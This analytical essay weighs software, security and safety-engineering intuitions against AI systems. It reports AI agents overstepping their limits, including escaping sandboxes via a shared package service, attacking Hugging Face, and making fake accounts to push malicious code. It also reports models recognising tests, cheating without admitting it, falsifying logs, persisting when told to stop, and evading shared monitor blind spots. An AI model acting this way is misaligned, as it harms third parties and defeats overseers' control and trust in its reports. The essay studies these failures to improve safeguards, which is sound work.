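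No group has had the practice needed to develop a trained intuition about human extinction. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but many of them chose the field because they already found those arguments convincing. Superforecasters are well calibrated on questions that resolve within a few years, though they did badly on AI. The question is what Ballantyne calls hybridized, meaning that it draws on more than one field, so it makes more sense to ask each group about the part it knows. The biosecurity panel roughly followed this approach when it estimated the risk of an epidemic if AI reached a certain level of capability. The panel was wrong about when AI would reach that level, but its risk estimate was still useful because AI testers could check whether a model had reached the level.

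## Which intuitions from ordinary software hold for AI

Programmers know a lot about how computer systems fail, and AI systems are computer systems. That knowledge still applies to the parts that people wrote, but it is a less reliable guide to the trained model.

### Written programs and trained models

To make a traditional spam filter, a programmer writes rules, such as one that blocks any message containing "free money". If the filter wrongly blocks a message from a bank, another programmer can find the rule responsible and change it. To train a filter instead, the programmer writes code that gives each word a number and adds up the numbers in a message to decide whether it is spam. The code checks its decisions against thousands of messages that people have already sorted. After each mistake, it shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the mistake smaller, so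 nobody chooses their final values.

Language models learn in much the same way. The training code has the model predict the next word of a text, measures the error *L*, and changes each number *w* in the model, called a weight, by −*η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the step size. A large model has billions of weights. Nobody can read all the text that shapes them either. One public collection, FineWeb, has about 11 trillion words, which would take some 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Later in training, people or other programs score the model's answers, and the code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

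David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, argues in *AI Is Not Software* (2024) that developers "grow" a model rather than write it, so people should stop thinking of it as software. He compares it to wedding photographs, which people store and edit with software but would never try to debug. Several engineers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that running a model means executing code from start to finish. Another noted that weights do something when a computer runs them, which photographs don't. A third compared AI systems to people, whose bodies run on chemistry although chemistry seldom explains why they did something.

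The engineers are right about the word "software", but Manheim's main point still holds because it concerns what people expect of software. A more serious objection is that he makes ordinary programs sound better than they are. He writes that there are clear methods for checking each part of a properly developed program. One engineer replied, "I wish the world worked like this." Many programs have no tests, some faults appear only with particular combinations of data and hardware, and some software is practically impossible to repair. The same engineer complained that people who stop thinking of AI as software drift into "dorm room philosophy debates" instead of dealing with problems they could fix. Both complaints are reasons to compare AI with software as it really is.

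### "A fault sits in a line of code"

An error in a one-byte counter caused the second Yakima accident with the Therac-25. Programmers spend their careers finding causes like this, so they expect to find one. In an AI system they often will, if the fault is in the code that passes requests to the model or displays its answers.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's ChatGPT put goblins, gremlins and similar creatures into its answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after that model's launch. Two-thirds of those mentions came from "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced only 2.5 per cent of responses. OpenAI found that one of the reward signals in Nerdy's training gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to other personalities. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt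 us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded quirk, especially when developers train on the model's own answers.

When ChatGPT mentioned goblins, the programmer's instinct to look for a specific cause was sound, because the cause was a faulty reward that people had built. But no line of code contained an instruction to mention goblins. OpenAI found the cause by comparing groups of answers, much as an epidemiologist compares groups of patients, and correcting the reward did not change the models already trained with it.

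From the outside, a large program can be nearly as baffling as an AI model, as Knight Capital's engineers found when their trading system malfunctioned in 2012. But the cause was in the code, and the SEC could later explain the failure step by step. It isn't clear that anyone could explain a model's failure from its weights in the same way.

Nobody can read a trained AI model like source code, though a programmer might assume that somebody can. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, have been trying. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues had described a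 similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The work is still useful. Anthropic now runs monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team doesn't yet trust them as a main line of defence.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text like a program's log can mislead, because a log contains whatever the programmer told the program to record, while a model can work out an answer without writing down the steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how much models can work out without writing. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working.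 For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who ran the tests, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

### "A fault once found can be fixed for good"

Programmers reproduce a fault, correct it and add a test that will fail if the fault comes back. Some corrections eliminate a whole class of fault. In SQL injection, for example, a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a command can take over the database. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can't treat the text as an instruction, whatever it contains.

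*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns that prompt injection may never have the kind of fix that SQL injection has, although the two look alike. In a typical case, someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page, and the assistant follows an instruction hidden in the page. The model receives the request and the page as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. The Record quotes the agency's advice to manage the remaining risk through "careful design, build, and operation". For instance, an engineer can make sure that an assistant that reads strangers' web pages cannot send money. This ordinary software fix limits the damage but does not remove the fault.

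Retraining is less likely than a software patch to remove a fault for good. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

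Old faults return in ordinary software too, when someone restores an old file or misses a machine, as Mitre did in 1988. The bigger difference is that an engineer who fixes a SQL injection flaw can explain why the attack can no longer work, while an engineer who retrains a model can usually say only that the bad behaviour didn't appear in the prompts she tried. If it appears in one prompt in 10,000, a check of 1,000 random prompts will miss it about nine times out of ten.

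### "Passing tests predicts behaviour in use"

Testing works because a program normally does the same thing when given the same input under the same conditions. When chance plays a part, testers can still use statistics to estimate how often a system fails. If it gets through 1,000 randomly chosen trials without a failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time. This holds only if the trials are a fair sample of real use, a condition that Ariane 5's engineers overlooked.

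One of the engineers who answered Manheim relied on the same reasoning. He argued that if nobody changes the weights after training, and the model's inputs in the real world are like those in a realistic simulator, it will be as reliable as it was in training and "cannot betray". This reasoning is good when applied to a model that sorts parcels or reads X-rays. It holds only if nothing in the input distinguishes a test from real work, or at least if the model doesn't respond to the difference.

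Recent language models can often tell a test from real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports on tests of models before their release. In one of these tests, according to ifeng, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. Ordinary software can detect tests too. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, but somebody at the company had written code for that purpose, which nobody has to do for a language model.

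The 96 per cent figure comes from one set of tests, and a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. If the model raised the question just as often in real work, tests would still be a fair guide. How far its behaviour changes matters more, and the best evidence on that comes from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda and colleagues recount that its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero in 2025. Interpretability researchers then found the pattern of internal activity that went with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Interfering with a model's internals might cause some bad behaviour by itself, but a clean result that disappears in this way is weak evidence that the model is well behaved.

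Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs and never in real use, the rate measured in testing will be 0.4 per cent, one twenty-fifth of the rate in real use.

Nobody outside Anthropic can make this correction for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema notes that in 43 per cent of the company's automated audits, readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic published little or nothing on whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers need to know the size of the effect to interpret the test results. AISI and Anthropic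 also disagree about why newer models behave better than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model. The two explanations are improved training and awareness of being evaluated (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

### "The program does only what it was told"

Beginning programmers learn that a computer follows their instructions even when they are stupid. Knight Capital's old trading function did exactly what its code specified. A payroll program may pay people the wrong amount, but it won't start writing to their relatives, because nobody programmed it to.

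In July 2026 AISI found that Mythos 5 had gone well beyond its instructions in a cybersecurity exercise. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic normally applies to released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

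A programmer could reply that the model did what it was told, since its task was to get the data and nobody had told it to leave strangers alone. This reply has some merit, and it resembles Stuart Russell's worry about badly specified objectives. But the intuition that software does what it is told is useful only if people can roughly predict a system's behaviour from its instructions, and nobody would have predicted the fake accounts from that task.

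Clearer facts about who was real would not necessarily have prevented the attack either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed similar results.

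The intuition still holds for what the surrounding software permits. An engineer in the discussion of *AI Is Not Software* gave the example of a chat-room bot whose framework only lets the model post messages, and only when someone types a keyword. The model may post something terrible, but it can't open an account elsewhere. Manheim replied that this constrains a model without controlling it, which is true, but constraints are still very useful. Without internet access, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer, whatever its reasoning, as long as the isolation held.

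### "It can simply be switched off"

Like ordinary software, an AI model can be switched off, because its weights are a file that does nothing until a computer runs it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI was able to pause its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, and that it resumed most of its testing around 1 October. But switching a model off doesn't help much with actions that people discover afterwards, and one of the three changes AISI had promised to make before resuming was to monitor tests in real time.

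Some of this can be automated. The engineer who described the chat-room bot pointed to self-driving cars, where ordinary software checks how confident the model is and whether the scene resembles its training data, and brakes if either check fails. He also suggested running several models side by side, although shared faults would make this less effective than it sounds, as they did for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. The confidence and training-data checks suit a car, which can usually stop safely, better than an open-ended task, where both might miss a fluent and confident plan to deceive a software maintainer.

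There is less evidence that models resist being stopped. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that follow-up tests revealed "resistance to stopping the attack". This only weakly supports Russell's argument about the coffee robot, because persisting with an attack is different from disabling an off switch. Programmers who say they can shut a model down are right if it runs on their own servers, they notice the problem in time, and they can manage without it. But once a company has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, so programmers can't shut it down everywhere.

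### Habits that carry over well

Several engineering habits apply to AI almost unchanged, mainly because they don't depend on understanding how a system works inside. Experienced engineers distrust demonstrations because whoever gives one chooses what to show. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes a case from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had a model build a set of test questions. Each question already contained its answer, which made the set useless. When asked for samples, the model showed some neatly formatted ones and didn't mention the flaw. When asked whether it noticed any problems, it identified the flaw at once.

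Asking the model directly isn't always enough, however. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. An engineer is therefore better protected if she runs the finished work on her own inputs than if she asks the model how it went.

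Version control also works for AI. It records every change so that people can compare versions or go back to an old one. For AI, the record has to include the training data, reward signals and standing instructions as well as the code. Going back to an old model is in one way easier than correcting the current one, because a saved copy of the weights restores the old model exactly. Developers also have to restore the code and settings around it.

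Releasing a product to a few users first is valuable for AI too, because tests before release can miss behaviour that appears only in use. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its Mythos Preview model before wider use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute wants developers to rely more on staged release and live monitoring than on tests before release. This seems right, although a staged release gives little protection if the first serious failure is a very large one.

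Reviews of AI incidents also need to examine the causes of the model's behaviour. AISI's first report on Mythos 5 covered what had happened and AISI's immediate response, as a review of any computer failure would. AISI and Anthropic then separately investigated why the model had acted as it did, which took experiments on the model as well as reading the records. Lindsey gives the growing need for such investigations as one reason his team changed its priorities.

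Programmers expect users to do things that no designer imagined, as students in Chicago did with the Therac-20. This expectation is even more useful for AI than for ordinary software, because a chatbot accepts any sentence, while a form with four buttons limits what a user can try. People have talked a sales chatbot into offering a car for $1.

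## Which lessons from security, safety engineering and earlier technologies hold for AI

The people who talked a chatbot into offering a car for $1 were looking for a weak point. Programmers learn to expect such users, but security specialists plan for them from the start, by assuming a determined adversary and asking how much effort they would need to find a weak point.

### Misuse by people

This habit changes how people interpret a failure rate. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. An engineer used to random faults would call that rate negligible, because an ordinary user will almost certainly never type such a prompt. But someone who wants the recipe can have a program try prompts day and night, vary the ones that come closest and publish the one that works. A security specialist would therefore ask how many days the search takes.

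Criminals already use AI to search for weaknesses in other people's computers. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers had combined software designed to test defences with cheap AI models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attacks were faster, more thorough and cheap to run in large numbers, so an attacker could take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

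That autumn, a security engineer who insisted that the old defences still worked was therefore right about most known attacks. However, the NCSC also said that these attacks were noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC would be less likely to know about quieter attacks, which might be harder to prevent.

Evidence that AI could also find new ways in came a week later. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. In April the best result had been against a small, weakly defended network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and devised new techniques. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4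 hours and cost $168.

The result undermines the assumption that attackers will stick to familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But the result doesn't show that criminals can do this to a well-run company today, because the test made some things easier for the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were there to respond, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

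### Isolation and the Hugging Face attack

Security engineers also rely on isolation. They run programs they don't trust in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. On 1 July 2026 Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, described the company's sandboxes at a conference. According to the technology news site The Stack, he warned that an "overzealous" model might try to take over its machine to be helpful. He recommended giving each sandbox its own small virtual machine, so that an agent that took over the sandbox still wouldn't control the computer underneath. He said this made escape much harder but not impossible.

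The agents got out another way, through a shared package service that OpenAI had connected to their sandboxes so that they could install software. The service could reach the internet, and agents in training found that they could use it to get online and to leave each other messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, five weeks before Bhardwaj's talk.

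One team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. But when the package service broke down on 4 July, the leaders who handled the incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Security staff closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. By 8 July, agents in a new cybersecurity evaluation had created another board and were online again. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They also got further into OpenAI's systems before a security alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the evaluation.

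OpenAI let outside investigators examine the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this. The counts are approximate because the investigators had to use AI tools, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long records.

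Bhardwaj may have been right to trust virtual machines, but a strong sandbox isolates an agent only if all its connections are safe too. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents had never needed live access to the package service. A person or another program could have fetched the packages and put them somewhere the agents could read but not write. This ordinary security measure would have removed both the message board and the route to the internet.

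Keirstead also criticised the apparent lack of monitoring. More than six weeks passed between the first unintended internet access and the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI had time to act on the early signs. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, adds that OpenAI judged the model's intent only once, at the start of the test. In his view, a long task can create new risks, so developers should reassess an agent whenever it gains a new ability (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). This would apply to an agent that has just reached the internet.

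### Whether the model itself is an adversary

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recommends safeguards that would hold even if a model were trying to defeat them. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems, doubts that security methods are right for harm that a model causes, because security protects a system from its surroundings. For such harm she prefers safety methods, which protect the surroundings from the system. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she therefore recommends threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and how, mainly for cases in which someone tampers with a model.

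The July agents are good evidence for Redwood's approach. An adversary needs only a reason to search for weak points, even without malice, and the agents searched for them in the package service, the scorer and Hugging Face. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, though only in what looked like small tests. An engineer who assumes that an agent's records will be accurate could therefore design a monitor that misses the behaviour she most needs to detect.

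But people who think of the model as a burglar can overlook the easiest remedies, which involve changing its assignment. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to report them, might have prevented much of the searching. AI researchers are more likely than security specialists to know why a model is trying to get past a barrier, although security specialists are well placed to judge whether it will hold.

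### Failure rates need a defined setting

Like Leveson, Khlaaf thinks that machine safety methods based on the failure rates of parts are a poor fit for ordinary programs. She thinks they fit trained models even less well, because engineers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Software checks still matter for the code around a model. Khlaaf mentions an AI system in which an invalid number in that code caused uncontrolled acceleration.

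She prefers system safety engineering, in which analysts begin with the harms they want to prevent and examine everything that could contribute to them, including the people involved. Even this approach has two gaps for AI. Nobody has a good way to estimate how often a model will fail in previously unseen ways. Many of the methods that give engineers confidence in a program, such as mathematical proof that it meets its specification, also don't yet work for trained models.

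Khlaaf's main proposal is to assess the risks of a general-purpose AI model separately for each use. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose engineers describe the conditions in which a car should work properly, called its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. Similarly, aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general.

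For example, a model might give a dangerous answer to one in 50 questions about children's medicine doses and one in 5,000 questions about anything else. If one in 1,000 questions to a public chatbot is about children's doses, the chatbot gives a dangerous answer about once in 4,500 questions. In a children's hospital where half the questions are about doses, the same model gives a dangerous answer about once in 100. Both rates are correct, but a hospital that relied on the public figure would underestimate its risk by a factor of about 45. Neither rate is a good guide to how often the model would give dangerous answers if an attacker chose the questions.

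A hospital can define its setting fairly easily, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything that customers will do with it. Even a written description of where a system should operate is reassuring only if the system is isolated well enough to stay there. OpenAI had defined a closed evaluation in July, and the agents left it.

Khlaaf also accuses AI developers of confusing safety with alignment, by which she means that a system does what people intend. A self-driving car can follow its instruction to get into the turning lane and still force another driver to brake hard. She is right that obeying instructions doesn't make a system safe for bystanders. But agents also harmed a bystander, Hugging Face, while doing something OpenAI had not intended. Safety engineers therefore now have to worry about keeping a model to its intended task, even if that is never enough to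 make it safe.

### Copies of one model as backups

The obvious AI equivalent of a second shut-off channel is to have one model check another. Suppose the checker misses 5 per cent of harmful actions. Two checkers with independent faults would together miss one in 400. But if they are copies of the same model, they share its blind spots, much as Ariane 5's two guidance units shared one error. If 4 of the 5 percentage points come from kinds of action that no copy detects, two copies will still miss just over 4 per cent, and twenty will miss about 4 per cent. An agent that discovered which kinds of action these are could use only those and get past every copy every time.

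The July incident suggests that copies may also encourage each other to misbehave. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but they wanted to help their "peers". OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

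These agents could talk to each other, so the 90 per cent doesn't measure how often separate copies would make the same mistake. Still, an engineer who had counted on some of the agents to object or raise the alarm would have been disappointed. A model from another company might be a better checker, but Knight and Leveson's 27 programs shared faults even though different people had written them. It is safer to add a backup that works differently, such as a spending limit or a network connection that stays closed regardless of the model's output.

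### What earlier disasters suggest

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that traditional safety methods apply to AI, although many writers on AI safety assume it is too new for them. They argue that organisations keep failing to learn the same lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle. Companies underestimate risks, reward growth over caution, constantly rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame when it fails.

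Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and the aircraft had two fatal crashes. A company makes a similar argument when it puts a chatbot into a hospital because the chatbot worked well in customer service.

OpenAI's July incident fits at least two of the lessons. First, each sandbox could be well built and still be connected to the others through the package service they shared. Inspecting one sandbox would not have revealed this, just as inspecting one firm's trading program would not have revealed the danger in 1987. An analyst who listed everything the sandboxes had in common would have found the weakness without needing to predict a message board. Second, the warning signs of late May did not reach the people who needed them. Similarly,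 some engineers knew before the Challenger launch that cold weather was dangerous for the shuttle's seals.

Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of the common promise that a human will supervise the AI. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help. People in that position tend to lose concentration, so someone who must approve hundreds of an AI system's decisions a day is a weaker safeguard than the word "oversight" suggests.

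The paper's evidence comes from disasters, but many companies rush and discourage bad news without having one, so it is hard to know how much each bad habit raises the risk. Kroll and colleagues also dismiss the question of extinction without answering it, arguing that it distracts from real systems. But the July agents were a real system, and they acted in ways that no person had directed, so it seems a mistake to treat the organisation and the model's behaviour as rival explanations.

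### Normal technology or an unforgiving one

People who compare AI with earlier technologies have reached opposite conclusions about it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be similarly slow to hand important decisions to AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. This would give people time to find problems and apply familiar controls such as audits, limited access and automatic shut-offs.

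Their argument assumes that AI does serious harm mainly after organisations have decided to adopt it. That is reasonable for job losses, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed partly because he ignored the role of adoption. But the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model with no customers, so slow or careful adoption could not have limited the harm. Attackers have also adopted AI faster than most organisations would.

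Slow adoption can make things worse when people are slow to adopt defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, blamed the growing threat on weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen, and probably the one on Hugging Face too. The events of 2026 therefore support their confidence in familiar controls more than their confidence that people will have time to apply them.

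In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare controlling a superintelligent AI with building space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. They argue that controlling such an AI combines what makes each of the other tasks difficult.

Engineers can't retrieve a space probe for repair, so a mistake they discover after launch may be final. They can often correct its software by radio, but only while its receiver works. An AI developer similarly depends on the system continuing to accept corrections, and the comparison with a probe assumes that people will be unable to correct an AI system once it is powerful enough to be really dangerous. The July incident was correctable. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI locked away the model's weights. But OpenAI had repaired the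 package service only days before agents found another way through it, and the July agents provide little evidence about a system capable of preventing such corrections.

In a reactor, a reaction can feed on itself and grow faster than the operators can respond, and the margin between normal running and disaster can be narrow. The comparison applies to AI only if some process there speeds itself up in the same way. Activity on the message board did so slightly. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and the discoveries they posted helped later arrivals to do more. But the activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, and the agents had built better tools without making themselves more intelligent. Chernobyl also supports more than one lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise how little room for error the reactor left its operators, while Kroll and colleagues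 emphasise Soviet haste and poor record-keeping before the accident. Both were causes, but better management is an obvious remedy only for the haste and poor record-keeping.

The comparison with computer security has the most supporting evidence from 2026. It assumes that an AI system will search for the unusual case its designers overlooked, as agents did in both the Hugging Face attack and AISI's test network. But defenders can also use AI to search for flaws. Horne said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. The NCSC's David Chismon still expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

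Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, tries to combine the two readings. He argues that societies eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, and expects AI to be manageable in most respects but to carry a small risk of catastrophe. The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because an upheaval that killed everyone would leave no one to record it. His practical tests are more useful. He would see a sign of a real break with the past if AI systems began to improve their own training without human oversight, or if harm grew faster than people's ability to control it. The July incident is mixed evidence on control, since OpenAI missed the early signs but tightened its safeguards afterwards.

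*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a useful lesson, in reply to critics who often object that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of technology while AI has uses everywhere. For example, inspectors can keep track of uranium by counting it, but this would not work for a model's weights because anyone who has the file can copy it. The engineering intuitions below also hold only under certain conditions, and it is useful to learn why they fail outside them.

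| Intuition | Source field | What it predicts | When it transfers | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests shows that a system works | Ordinary software | The system will behave in use as it did in testing | Real use resembles the tests, and the model doesn't respond to any difference | The model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Someone will search for the weak point | Security | A very rare failure becomes common once an attacker finds it | People misuse a model, or agents try to get past an obstacle | Engineers strengthen the barrier and overlook the task or training that led the model to push against it |
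| A sandbox keeps a program from doing harm | Security | Nothing inside can affect anything outside | Engineers have closed or are watching every connection | Sandboxes share a service that nobody thought of as a way out |
| Past failures give a reliable failure rate | Hardware safety | The rate will stay about the same | Physical parts wear out under steady conditions | The model moves to a new setting, or an attacker chooses the inputs |
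| A second unit makes failure much less likely | Hardware safety | Both units will rarely fail together | The backup works in a different way, like a spending limit | The backup is a copy of the same model |
| Safe parts can form a dangerous system | System safety | Accidents come from connections between parts and from poor management | AI agents share tools, or a company ignores warning signs | Analysts assume that good management can make up for not understanding the model |
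| New technology spreads slowly | Economic history | People will have time to adapt | Organisations must reorganise before they can use it | The system acts before anyone adopts it, or defences spread more slowly than attacks |
| The first serious failure may be the last | Space probes and nuclear reactors | Learning from mistakes will come too late | People can't stop or correct the system | People can still cut off its access and repair the damage |
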